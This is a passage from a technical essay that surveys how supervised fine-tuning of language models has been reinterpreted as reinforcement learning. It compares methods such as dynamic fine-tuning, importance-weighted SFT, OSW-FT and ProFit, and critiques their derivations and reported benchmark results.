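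The variance of the estimator on the right-hand side does grow rapidly as the probability of $y^*$ falls. At a probability of 0.1, the update is ten times the SFT gradient one time in ten and zero otherwise, so its variance is nine times the gradient's squared size. At a probability of 0.001, the variance is 999 times the squared size. But SFT doesn't use this estimator. It takes $y^*$ from the dataset and computes the left-hand side directly, so sampling adds no noise.

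The identity is also too general to explain a failure specific to SFT. Multiplying and dividing by a probability works for any model trained by maximum likelihood, which means raising the log-probability of the data. That includes image classifiers and language model pretraining. If the weight were enough to prevent generalisation, pretraining should fail too, yet it gives language models most of the abilities that SFT later damages.

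*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) treats the product $r(y)\,w(y)$ as SFT's implicit reward, which is also odd because the expected value of that product is always exactly 1. At the start of the example, the model gives C with probability 0.1 and receives a reward of 10 when it does. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the reward for C falls to 2. Every policy has the same expected reward, so SFT can't be maximising this reward in the usual sense. The gradient is non-zero only because the derivation treats the weight as a constant at each step and recomputes it at the next. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the weight separate from the reward, and they describe their reading as "solely" a "theoretical lens".

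The weight does, however, measure how far the demonstrations are from the model, which is relevant to forgetting. If demonstrations come from a distribution $q$ over answers, the weight becomes $q(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the average of its logarithm over the demonstrations is the KL divergence from $q$ to the model. Suppose that B and C are both correct. A demonstrator who always gives C produces a weight of 10 on C and 0 on B, while the model's own correct samples have a weight of 2.5 on both. The logarithms of 10 and 2.5 are 2.30 and 0.92, the same distances in nats as in the earlier argument for training on a model's own samples. Shrinking the update when the weight is large slows the model's movement toward a distant demonstration but doesn't reduce the distance.

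The diagnosis might still be right for a simpler reason. Whether or not SFT is read as reinforcement learning, its loss pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and some of those may be a demonstrator's quirks that aren't worth learning. Experiments are needed to determine whether pushing less on such tokens is better.

### A lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, compare objectives instead of gradients. Suppose that a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as a group of human writers or another model, produces answers, and a filter keeps only the good ones. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for an answer that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. The expected reward of the model in training can be written as an average over the reference policy's answers:

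$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, R(y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \geq 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

On the right-hand side, only the log-probability of the answers that passed the filter depends on the model, so maximising that side is the same as running SFT on the filtered data. The reward in this result is real, since it reflects whatever standard the filter applied. The derivation assumes that the reference policy gives some probability to every answer the model can produce. Qin and Springenberg take the bound from older work on reward-weighted regression, and their contribution is to apply it to fine-tuning language models.

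The bound is exact when the model matches the reference policy, because every ratio $u$ is then 1. It loosens as the model moves away from that policy. The gap is largest when the model's probability of giving an answer that sometimes passes approaches zero, because $1 + \log u$ falls without limit as $u$ approaches zero.

Their example is a machine with two arms. The right arm always pays 1, and the left arm pays 1 half the time. The reference policy pulls each arm equally often, and the filter keeps only the pulls that paid. Right pulls make up two-thirds of the filtered data, so that is the share SFT learns. The formula shows why SFT stops there:

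| Share of right pulls | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (reference policy) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 (SFT) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 (best policy) | 1.00 | −∞ |

The bound peaks at two-thirds and then collapses, although the true reward keeps rising.

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce another distribution, $q$, and apply the inequality to $\pi_\theta/q$ instead:

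$$J(\theta) \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right]$$

This bound is exact when $q$ equals the current model. The resulting method, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), multiplies each answer's loss by $q/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model. Once the model pulls right two-thirds of the time, right pulls have a weight of 1.33 and left pulls 0.67. The ratio of right to left pulls in the weighted data is then four to one instead of two to one. The ratio rises to eight to one in the next round, and eventually the model always pulls right.

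Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures, which is possible because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is known. If the reference policy pulled both arms equally often and only half as many left pulls survived, half of the left pulls must have failed. The same compounding amplifies chance imbalances, so two equally good answers may not remain equally likely. In long answers, the weights can become extreme or leave most of the data with almost no effect on training, so the method clips or smooths them.

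They tested iw-SFT by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. The resulting model scored 66.7 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7 per cent for ordinary SFT, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, iw-SFT scored 64.1 per cent and ordinary SFT 60.6. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the scores were 94.8 and 94.4.

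Even if the gains are real, they are poor evidence for the theory. Qin and Springenberg had no access to the parameters of Gemini Flash, which they name as the source of the traces, so they used the starting model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight therefore compares the current model with the starting model and contains no information about which traces failed the filter. It mainly emphasises demonstrations that the model has already learned well.

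In their experiments on simulated robots, the importance weights are closer to those in the theory, because they estimated the reference policy by imitating all the data before filtering. They compared versions of the method with and without the weights, both of which sampled better trajectories more often. The weights made little difference on five of the six locomotion datasets, raising the score by no more than 1.6 points, but on the sixth they raised it from 66.2 to 75.8.

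The bound concerns reward on the new task and doesn't directly address forgetting, but it helps explain why the source of the data matters. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), training only on positive examples tends to keep the model close to the distribution that produced them. If that distribution is the model's own, this should limit drift, although the models in Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs still forgot a great deal. If the data comes from another model, the same tendency pulls the student away from its old behaviour.

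### Implicit reward learning

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, begin with a standard objective in imitation learning. The learner minimises a divergence between its own behaviour and the expert's, plus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the initial model $\pi_0$. The derivation has three steps:

1. A mathematical duality turns the divergence into an optimisation over a function $r$, which acts as a reward. An inner problem finds the policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty. An outer problem adjusts $r$.
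2. The inner problem has a known solution, the initial model's distribution tilted towards rewarded answers. Solving that formula for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, plus terms for the expected future reward. Each policy thus has a matching reward, and adjusting one adjusts the other.
3. Substituting this reward into the outer problem, with total variation distance as the divergence, leaves the average of $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the demonstrations, plus terms that Wang and colleagues treat as constants. Maximising this is SFT.

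The same log-ratio is the implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If SFT raises an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, its implicit reward is $\beta \ln 4$, or about $1.39\beta$.

Every policy, including one that fine-tuning has ruined, is optimal for the reward built from its own log-ratio. The fact that a model is optimal for its implicit reward is therefore not evidence that it learned anything useful.

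The third step also has a gap. The function that represents total variation in the duality is the identity only for inputs between −1/2 and 1/2, so the reward has to stay within that range. The proof includes a restriction of this kind, then substitutes a log-ratio that can take any value. Without the restriction, the identity function no longer represents total variation, but a requirement that the learner match the expert exactly. That requirement fairly describes SFT's target, and it explains why the KL penalty disappears. When the demonstrations completely determine the best policy, a penalty for leaving the initial model can't change it.

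The practical point in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* still holds despite this objection. For each demonstration, $\log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ is constant, so its gradient is zero and nothing in the SFT loss pulls the model back towards its starting point. Wang and colleagues suggest a smaller learning rate as a heuristic substitute. This limits how far the model moves in a given number of steps but, unlike a penalty, doesn't pull it back.

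They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on a dataset of conversations, followed by DPO or a related method, SimPO. They lowered the SFT learning rate from the usual $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for Mistral. The table below gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, after correction for answer length:

| | Usual learning rate | Smaller learning rate |
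|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT only | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| Mistral, SFT only | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Mistral, SFT then DPO | 15.6 | 21.5 |

Most of the benefit appeared only after DPO, and not every score improved. Mistral's win rate after SimPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 22.6 to 14.9. The results for the usual learning rate come from models that other researchers released, so differences in training code may explain part of the gap.

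Other divergences produce losses in which the initial model does affect the gradient. With $\rho = \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ and the future-reward terms omitted, the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence gives the objective $\rho - \rho^2/4$, whose slope is $1 - \rho/2$. This slope shrinks as a demonstration becomes more likely and reaches zero when the demonstration is about 7.4 times as likely as under the initial model. The squared Hellinger distance gives a slope of $1/(1+\rho)^2$, which also shrinks as $\rho$ grows but never reaches zero.

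Both objectives gave lower AlpacaEval scores than SFT at first, but higher ones after DPO. For Mistral, the score after DPO was 21.5 with SFT, 23.1 with Pearson and 23.6 with Hellinger. For Llama, the gains over SFT were only 0.7 and 0.2 points. This may be because a model that has moved less is a better starting point for later training. The experiments don't show whether such a model also forgets less, because they measured instruction following, the skill being trained.

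### One reading, opposite remedies

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also views SFT as a form of reinforcement learning, in a similar way to DFT, but proposes nearly the opposite remedy. This inconsistency suggests that the view does not reveal what is wrong with SFT.

The derivation begins with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. With $p$ as the baseline, a correct answer has an advantage of $1 - p$. In the policy gradient, correct answers contribute in proportion to $p(1-p)$, because the model produces one with probability $p$. SFT has a correct answer for every prompt, so it replaces the first factor with 1. It also replaces the advantage with 1, whether or not the model can already solve the problem.

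Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning (OSW-FT) restores the advantage. For each prompt, the model samples two answers and a program checks them. OSW-FT then multiplies the demonstration's loss by one minus the fraction that are correct, so the weight is 1, 0.5 or 0. The model never trains on the sampled answers, which only set the weight. The derivation replaces the success rate with 1 in one place but keeps it in another, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the result is "not an algebraic identity".

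The differences are easy to see in the earlier example, if C is the only correct answer and training raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The methods multiply the SFT update for C by these amounts:

| Method | Multiplier | C at 0.1 | C at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | current probability | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| iw-SFT, before clipping | current probability ÷ starting probability | 1 | 4 |
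| Pearson objective | $1 - \rho/2$ | 1 | 0.31 |
| OSW-FT, on average | 1 − success rate | 0.9 | 0.6 |

As the model learns the answer, DFT and iw-SFT increase the weight, while the Pearson objective and OSW-FT reduce it. Gan and colleagues scale the update by the token's probability only when that probability is below a threshold. A single derivation can also justify different weights, since Zhu and colleagues show that DFT corresponds to one choice of $q$ in the lower bound that Qin and Springenberg used to derive iw-SFT.

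Wen and colleagues tested OSW-FT on Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions with worked solutions from a much larger model. On MATH-500, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.0 per cent with OSW-FT and 76.4 with SFT. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4 before fine-tuning, 52.2 after SFT and 57.4 after OSW-FT. The smallest model scored 24.2 with either method.

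On GPQA Diamond, which tests science instead of mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 25.8 per cent before fine-tuning, 17.2 after SFT and 26.3 after OSW-FT. Random guessing on this four-option test would score 25 per cent, so the SFT model's much lower score suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The results are therefore weak evidence that SFT made the model lose knowledge of science or that OSW-FT prevented such a loss.

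Since OSW-FT reduces the average size of the updates, it might simply work like a smaller learning rate. To check this, the researchers trained the smallest model with updates scaled by random weights that had the same average. The model scored 21.4 on MATH-500, compared with 24.0 under OSW-FT. This suggests that the choice of prompts matters, although the difference is only 13 questions out of 500.

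OSW-FT and DFT both outperformed SFT on mathematics in their own papers, so we can't conclude from these gains that either derivation has identified the true fault in SFT. Wen and colleagues didn't compare the two directly. OSW-FT's weights depend on how often the model solves the problem, while DFT's depend on the probability the model assigns to the demonstration's tokens. If the model often solves a problem but assigns the demonstration's wording low probability, both methods give the demonstration little weight. The methods differ most when the model can't solve the problem and the demonstration contains something new to it. OSW-FT then applies nearly the full SFT update, while DFT applies very little of it to the unfamiliar tokens.

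## Dynamic fine-tuning: weighting each token by the model's own probability

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives it. It otherwise matches SFT, using the same demonstrations and no sampling, reward or second model. Wu and colleagues derived the method from the importance-sampling identity. That derivation doesn't establish what is wrong with SFT, but the method could still work for other reasons.

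### The loss

The derivation concerns whole answers, so it leads first to a loss weighted by the probability of the complete demonstration:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}^{\text{answer}}(\theta) = -\,\mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

Here sg is the stop-gradient, which treats the quantity in brackets as a constant when computing the update. Without it, training would minimise $-p\log p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This loss is zero at both $p=0$ and $p=1$ and peaks at about $p=0.37$, so training would push any demonstration token with a probability below 0.37 towards zero. With the stop-gradient, the probability only scales the size of each token's update, and the direction is the same as in SFT.

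This version has a numerical problem. An answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability below $10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Wu and colleagues therefore weight each token separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

A training program already computes $-\log p$ for every token, and the exponential of minus that number is $p$. The whole method therefore fits in one line of PyTorch, applied before the losses are averaged:

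`loss = loss * torch.exp(-loss).detach()`

The `detach()` call implements the stop-gradient. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a single setting turns on DFT in that training library.

Weighting tokens instead of whole answers also changes what the method optimises. The answer-level loss gives the policy gradient for the exact-match reward in the original derivation. The token-level loss treats each position as a separate task, in which the model sees the demonstration up to that point and earns a reward of 1 for matching the next token. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the demonstration text the model sees is still off-policy.

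Wu and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Before training, the model averaged 15.92 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks. Weighting whole answers left it at 15.75, and weighting tokens raised it to 31.58. They also tried giving all the tokens in an answer the same weight, the geometric mean of their probabilities, which avoids the numerical problem. That model scored 17.21, slightly below ordinary SFT's 18.01. The benefit seems to come from giving tokens within the same answer different weights, which departs from the original derivation.

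### Probability instead of log-probability

The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta p / p$. Multiplying by $p$ gives

$$p\,\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta p,$$

so each DFT update is the one that would maximise the token's probability instead of its logarithm. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, describe this objective as expected prediction accuracy. If the model guessed one token at each position of the demonstration, the sum of the probabilities would be the expected number of correct guesses.

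Under SFT, raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 improves the objective as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.8, because both probabilities double. Under DFT, the second increase improves the objective 400 times as much as the first.

The push on the demonstrated token's logit is $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT. The table shows both for three tokens, along with each token's share of the total push if an answer consisted of just these three:

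| Probability of the token | SFT push | DFT push | Share under SFT | Share under DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 63% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 3% | 14% |

Each token's share of the gradient probably matters more than the gradient's size. Wu and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which divides updates by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so shrinking every token's loss by the same factor would change little. DFT moves the greatest influence on training from tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, as in SFT, to tokens with a probability near one half.

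The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so DFT doesn't fix an exploding gradient at the model's output. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also notes this bound.

DFT, however, nearly ignores unlikely tokens. At a probability of 0.001, its gradient is a thousandth of SFT's. The difference persists for a long time because the gradient grows only as the probability grows. In a simplified case with two possible tokens and small gradient steps applied directly to their logits, DFT takes about six times as many steps as SFT to raise the demonstrated token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 130 times as many. Real training is less predictable because it uses AdamW and tokens share weights, but DFT clearly has trouble teaching tokens to which the model assigns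 very low probability.

### Older losses for classification

Wu and colleagues note that DFT reverses the idea behind focal loss, a popular loss for image recognition. Focal loss is $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label and $\gamma$ is often set to 2. With $\gamma = 2$, it multiplies the ordinary loss by about 0.90 when $p = 0.05$ and by 0.0025 when $p = 0.95$, so training concentrates on the examples the model gets wrong. DFT's multipliers at those probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, which favour tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. Wu and colleagues justify this by arguing that underfitting used to be the main problem, whereas large language models are more prone to overfitting and memorisation.

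Researchers have also trained image classifiers to maximise the probability itself. The corresponding loss, $1-p$, is known as the unhinged loss or, up to a factor of two, mean absolute error. They use it because it tolerates wrong labels. Its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the classifier predicts, so labels chosen uniformly at random add a constant to the average loss and don't affect which classifier is best. Cross-entropy, the loss used in SFT, lacks this property.

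Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, found that this tolerance can make training much slower. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, a network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92 per cent accuracy after seven passes through the data. With the $1-p$ loss, the best accuracy in 2,000 passes was 38.29 per cent. This is probably because an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so the $1-p$ loss pushes it towards the correct class with a strength of only about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy.

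A pretrained language model starts from a much better position on familiar material. *Beyond Log Likelihood* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the tokens of its mathematics demonstrations an average probability of 0.81 before any fine-tuning. DFT therefore gives most tokens a substantial weight, and the rest may be arbitrary choices of wording or mistakes. This seems to explain DFT's results better than the implicit reward does. Wu and colleagues suggest something similar in an appendix, where they compare DFT with imitation learning methods that discount actions to which an earlier policy assigned low probability, on the grounds that such actions are probably errors.

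### Results on mathematics

For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues took 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions, and trained five base models with SFT and DFT. They tested the models on MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions. Each score is the average accuracy over 16 sampled answers at temperature 1, which means sampling from the model's probabilities as they are. The table gives the averages across the five benchmarks:

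| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT outperformed SFT on every model, and on the two Qwen models its gain was about seven times as large. SFT made these models worse on some of the harder tests. On OlympiadBench, it lowered the smaller model's score from 15.88 to 12.63, while DFT raised it to 27.08. Models trained with DFT also learned quickly, reaching their best scores on most benchmarks within 120 updates, or roughly the first 31,000 examples.

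Other groups have reproduced the gap. *Beyond Log Likelihood* reports 17.00 for SFT and 32.75 for the probability objective on the smaller Qwen model. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* reports 15.41 and 32.31, averaged over three training runs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

A badly chosen learning rate could have put SFT at a disadvantage. The main runs used $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for every model except LLaMA-3.1-8B, which used $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model at $10^{-5}$, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Both methods did best at the two middle values, and DFT beat SFT at all four. Batch sizes between 32 and 256 made little difference. The comparison on mathematics is therefore reasonably fair, though it can't show which settings would best preserve other abilities.

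The quality of the demonstrations made more difference. When the researchers replaced NuminaMath's solutions with about 45,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and trained for three epochs, the smaller Qwen model scored 29.16 with SFT and 38.19 with DFT. DFT's lead shrank from 13.6 points to 9.0, and SFT on the new traces came close to DFT on the old solutions. Some of what DFT corrects may therefore be specific to NuminaMath, although the longer training could also have helped narrow the gap.

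DFT scored higher than importance-weighted SFT, Qin and Springenberg's method, on four of the five models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT scored 37.15 and importance-weighted SFT scored 39.60.

### Code and the model's own answers

For code, the researchers trained on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using the highest-rated answer to each. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 per cent on HumanEval before fine-tuning, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT. Its average across the eight programming languages in MultiPL-E was 57.8 before fine-tuning, 57.6 after SFT and 62.3 after DFT. In a test with a vision-language model, DFT scored between 0.4 and 1.9 points higher than SFT on the three benchmarks.

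They also applied DFT to answers that the model had written itself, which they call an offline reinforcement learning setting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered each of 100,000 questions four times before training, and a program kept the roughly 140,000 correct answers. The average mathematics scores after different kinds of training were:

| Training method | Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
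| SFT | own correct answers, saved before training | 23.97 |
| DPO | own correct and incorrect answers, saved before training | 23.20 |
| PPO | sampled during training | 28.66 |
| GRPO | sampled during training | 32.00 |
| DFT | own correct answers, saved before training | 35.43 |

PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO. DFT beat both without sampling anything during training, which is surprising if on-policy data is supposed to be the main advantage of reinforcement learning. However, the researchers report only one configuration of GRPO, with four rollouts per question, so DFT may not beat a well-tuned version. Small differences in score also mean little, since the paper gives two scores for DFT on the NuminaMath demonstrations, 31.58 and 30.67.

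### Sharper predictions

Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to training-set tokens before and after training. SFT raised probabilities overall, especially those of the least likely tokens. DFT sharply raised the probabilities of some tokens and lowered those of others, so more tokens ended up with very high or very low probabilities. DPO and the reinforcement learning methods produced a milder form of the same pattern as DFT.

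The least likely tokens after DFT were generally punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "let". Wu and colleagues compare this to teaching students to focus on the substance of an argument rather than its connecting words.

A less flattering explanation is that DFT's objective pushes the model towards the most common continuation. Suppose that, at some point in a solution, 60 per cent of the demonstrations continue with "so" and 40 per cent with "let". SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. DFT instead maximises the average probability of the demonstrated word. If the model gives "so" a probability of $p$ and "let" the rest, that average is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$, or $0.4 + 0.2p$, which is highest when $p=1$ and the model always writes "so". *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, in general, DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most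 common continuation in the data, provided that there is a single most common one and the initial model gives it some probability. Every demonstration with "let" then contains a token to which the model gives almost no probability.

This could inflate DFT's scores at temperature 1. Suppose a solution has 50 points at which one bad token would ruin it. A model with a 1 per cent chance of picking such a token at each point avoids them all in 61 per cent of its solutions. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the figure is 95 per cent, even if both models have the same most likely token at every step. Some of DFT's gain may therefore come from less random sampling rather than better mathematics. Testing both models with the most likely token at every step would show how much. The improvement may be just as useful to someone who wants one correct answer, but a model that gives little probability to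 alternatives has less to explore in later reinforcement learning.

### Natural Questions

Wu and colleagues also found that DFT fails on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users with answers in Wikipedia. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14. They conclude that DFT reinforces outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, and that SFT remains the better method for teaching facts.

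Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.02 and "Sydney" 0.6. The SFT gradient on the correct answer pushes the logit of "Canberra" up by 0.98 and that of "Sydney" down by 0.6. DFT multiplies both pushes by 0.02, the probability of "Canberra", which reduces them to about 0.02 and 0.01. If the model had given "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, DFT would have pushed its logit up by 0.24, about 12 times as much. DFT therefore teaches the model little on questions where it gives the correct answer a low probability, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

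Splitting the name into several tokens doesn't help. If "Canberra" is split into "Can" and "berra", learning the fact mostly means learning to predict "Can", which has a low probability. After "Can", the model already gives "berra" a high probability, so there is almost nothing left to learn from it.

In a mathematical solution, by contrast, many unlikely tokens are just one of several acceptable ways to phrase a step. DFT can't distinguish such a token from an unfamiliar fact, because its weight depends only on the token's probability. This explains why DFT gained nothing on Natural Questions, but not why accuracy fell below its starting level. The drop was 1.1 points in a single experiment and may be noise.

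### Trained skills and forgetting

Almost all of these experiments measure the skill being trained. SFT on mathematics lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME score from 6.68 to 2.48, which is a failure to learn the new task rather than forgetting. The code experiment comes closest to a test of forgetting, because UltraFeedback is a general collection of instructions and the 7-billion-parameter model already specialized in code. SFT lowered its HumanEval score by 7.3 points, while DFT did not lower it. But the researchers treated code as the target and didn't test other abilities.

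DFT might cause less forgetting than SFT, since it puts little weight on the tokens that would require the largest changes to the model's predictions. But it also concentrates probability on one continuation, which could affect text unrelated to the training task. DFT had no clear advantage on the general-knowledge and reasoning tests in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. Average scores after SFT and DFT differed by at most 0.7 points on the two Qwen2.5-Math models, and DFT scored 2.6 points lower on Qwen3-4B-Base. All three models scored higher on average after either kind of training than before it, so there was no overall forgetting for DFT to prevent.

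## When probability weighting helps, when it stops teaching, and how it has been repaired

DFT gives unlikely tokens less weight in training. This does little harm when those tokens only reflect a choice of wording, but it stops the model from learning when they carry a new fact, as on Natural Questions. Later work examines when the lower weight helps, and tries either to distinguish the two kinds of token or to limit how far training moves the model.

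### Strong and weak starting models

Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared loss functions across 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. Most of the losses belong to one family:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for the demonstrated token. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss becomes $-\log p$, the SFT loss. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient on the demonstrated token's logit has magnitude $p^\alpha(1-p)$, so a larger $\alpha$ discounts unlikely tokens more steeply. For a token with probability 0.05, the magnitude is 0.95 under SFT, 0.70 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.05 at $\alpha = 1$ and almost zero at $\alpha = 10$.

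The paper arranges tasks along a "model-capability continuum" according to how much the model already knows about them. Its main measure is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of the training answers before any fine-tuning. This was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical questions and 0.01 for puzzles in which the model has to read a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Results from across the range include these, in per cent:

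| Task | Model | Before training | SFT | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

On the puzzles, training with the $1-p$ loss made the model worse. A score for how closely the model's output resembled the right word fell from 44.9 to 10.2 under $1-p$, while SFT raised it to 82.5. Even within a single domain, the better loss depended on model size. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of increasing size on the same general instructions, SFT produced the better small model and $1-p$ the better large one.

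The theoretical explanation compares how fast each loss improves expected accuracy at the start of training. Suppose a strong model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, but the demonstration contains a different token, which the model gives 0.05. SFT pushes the right token's logit down by 0.9 and the other's up by 0.95. Weighting by probability shrinks both pushes to a twentieth of their size, so a bad demonstration does little harm. For a weak model, the theorem assumes that every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, probability weighting then multiplies every push by 0.00001, and the model hardly changes.

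This seems right but incomplete, because an optimiser such as AdamW would largely undo a shrinkage of the gradient that affected every token equally. The collapse on the puzzles suggests that training with $1-p$ instead concentrated the updates on the few tokens that the model could already predict.

In another experiment on mathematics, the researchers kept the SFT loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 38.16, slightly more than with $1-p$. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on only the most probable tenth of the tokens gave the best results. Tokens that are already probable can hardly contain new knowledge, so fine-tuning in this setting probably makes an existing skill more reliable rather than teaching a new one.

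The continuum's practical rule is to measure the average probability first and choose the loss accordingly. But an average can't show which unlikely tokens matter. The main experiments also test only the skills being trained, so they don't show whether either loss protects old abilities.

### Sorting tokens and answers by probability

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, go further than DFT and ignore unlikely tokens altogether. Their loss is

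$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ProFit}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[p_t > \tau\right]\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the current probability of the demonstrated token, $\tau$ is a fixed threshold and $T$ is the answer's length. The failure it targets is overfitting to the wording of a single reference answer. To justify the mask, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare several answers to the same question and label each token as core to the reasoning or as replaceable wording. Replaceable tokens dominated the low probabilities, and the difference between the two groups was highly significant ($p = 10^{-6}$). That is a fact about the groups, however. It doesn't make an individual unlikely token unimportant, and a fact the model has never seen would be both core and unlikely. ProFit gives such a token no direct training at all.

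The researchers trained on 2,000 general instructions and averaged scores on five tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 41.4 with SFT, 50.3 with DFT and 52.3 with ProFit. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.7, 22.4 and 27.0, so DFT did worse than SFT and ProFit did only slightly better. The paper has no separate test of forgetting, but some scores fell below their starting level. On IFEval, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 52.6 before training, 36.7 after SFT, 49.9 after DFT and 58.0 after ProFit. Since the training data were instructions, the drops may reflect poor learning as much as forgetting.

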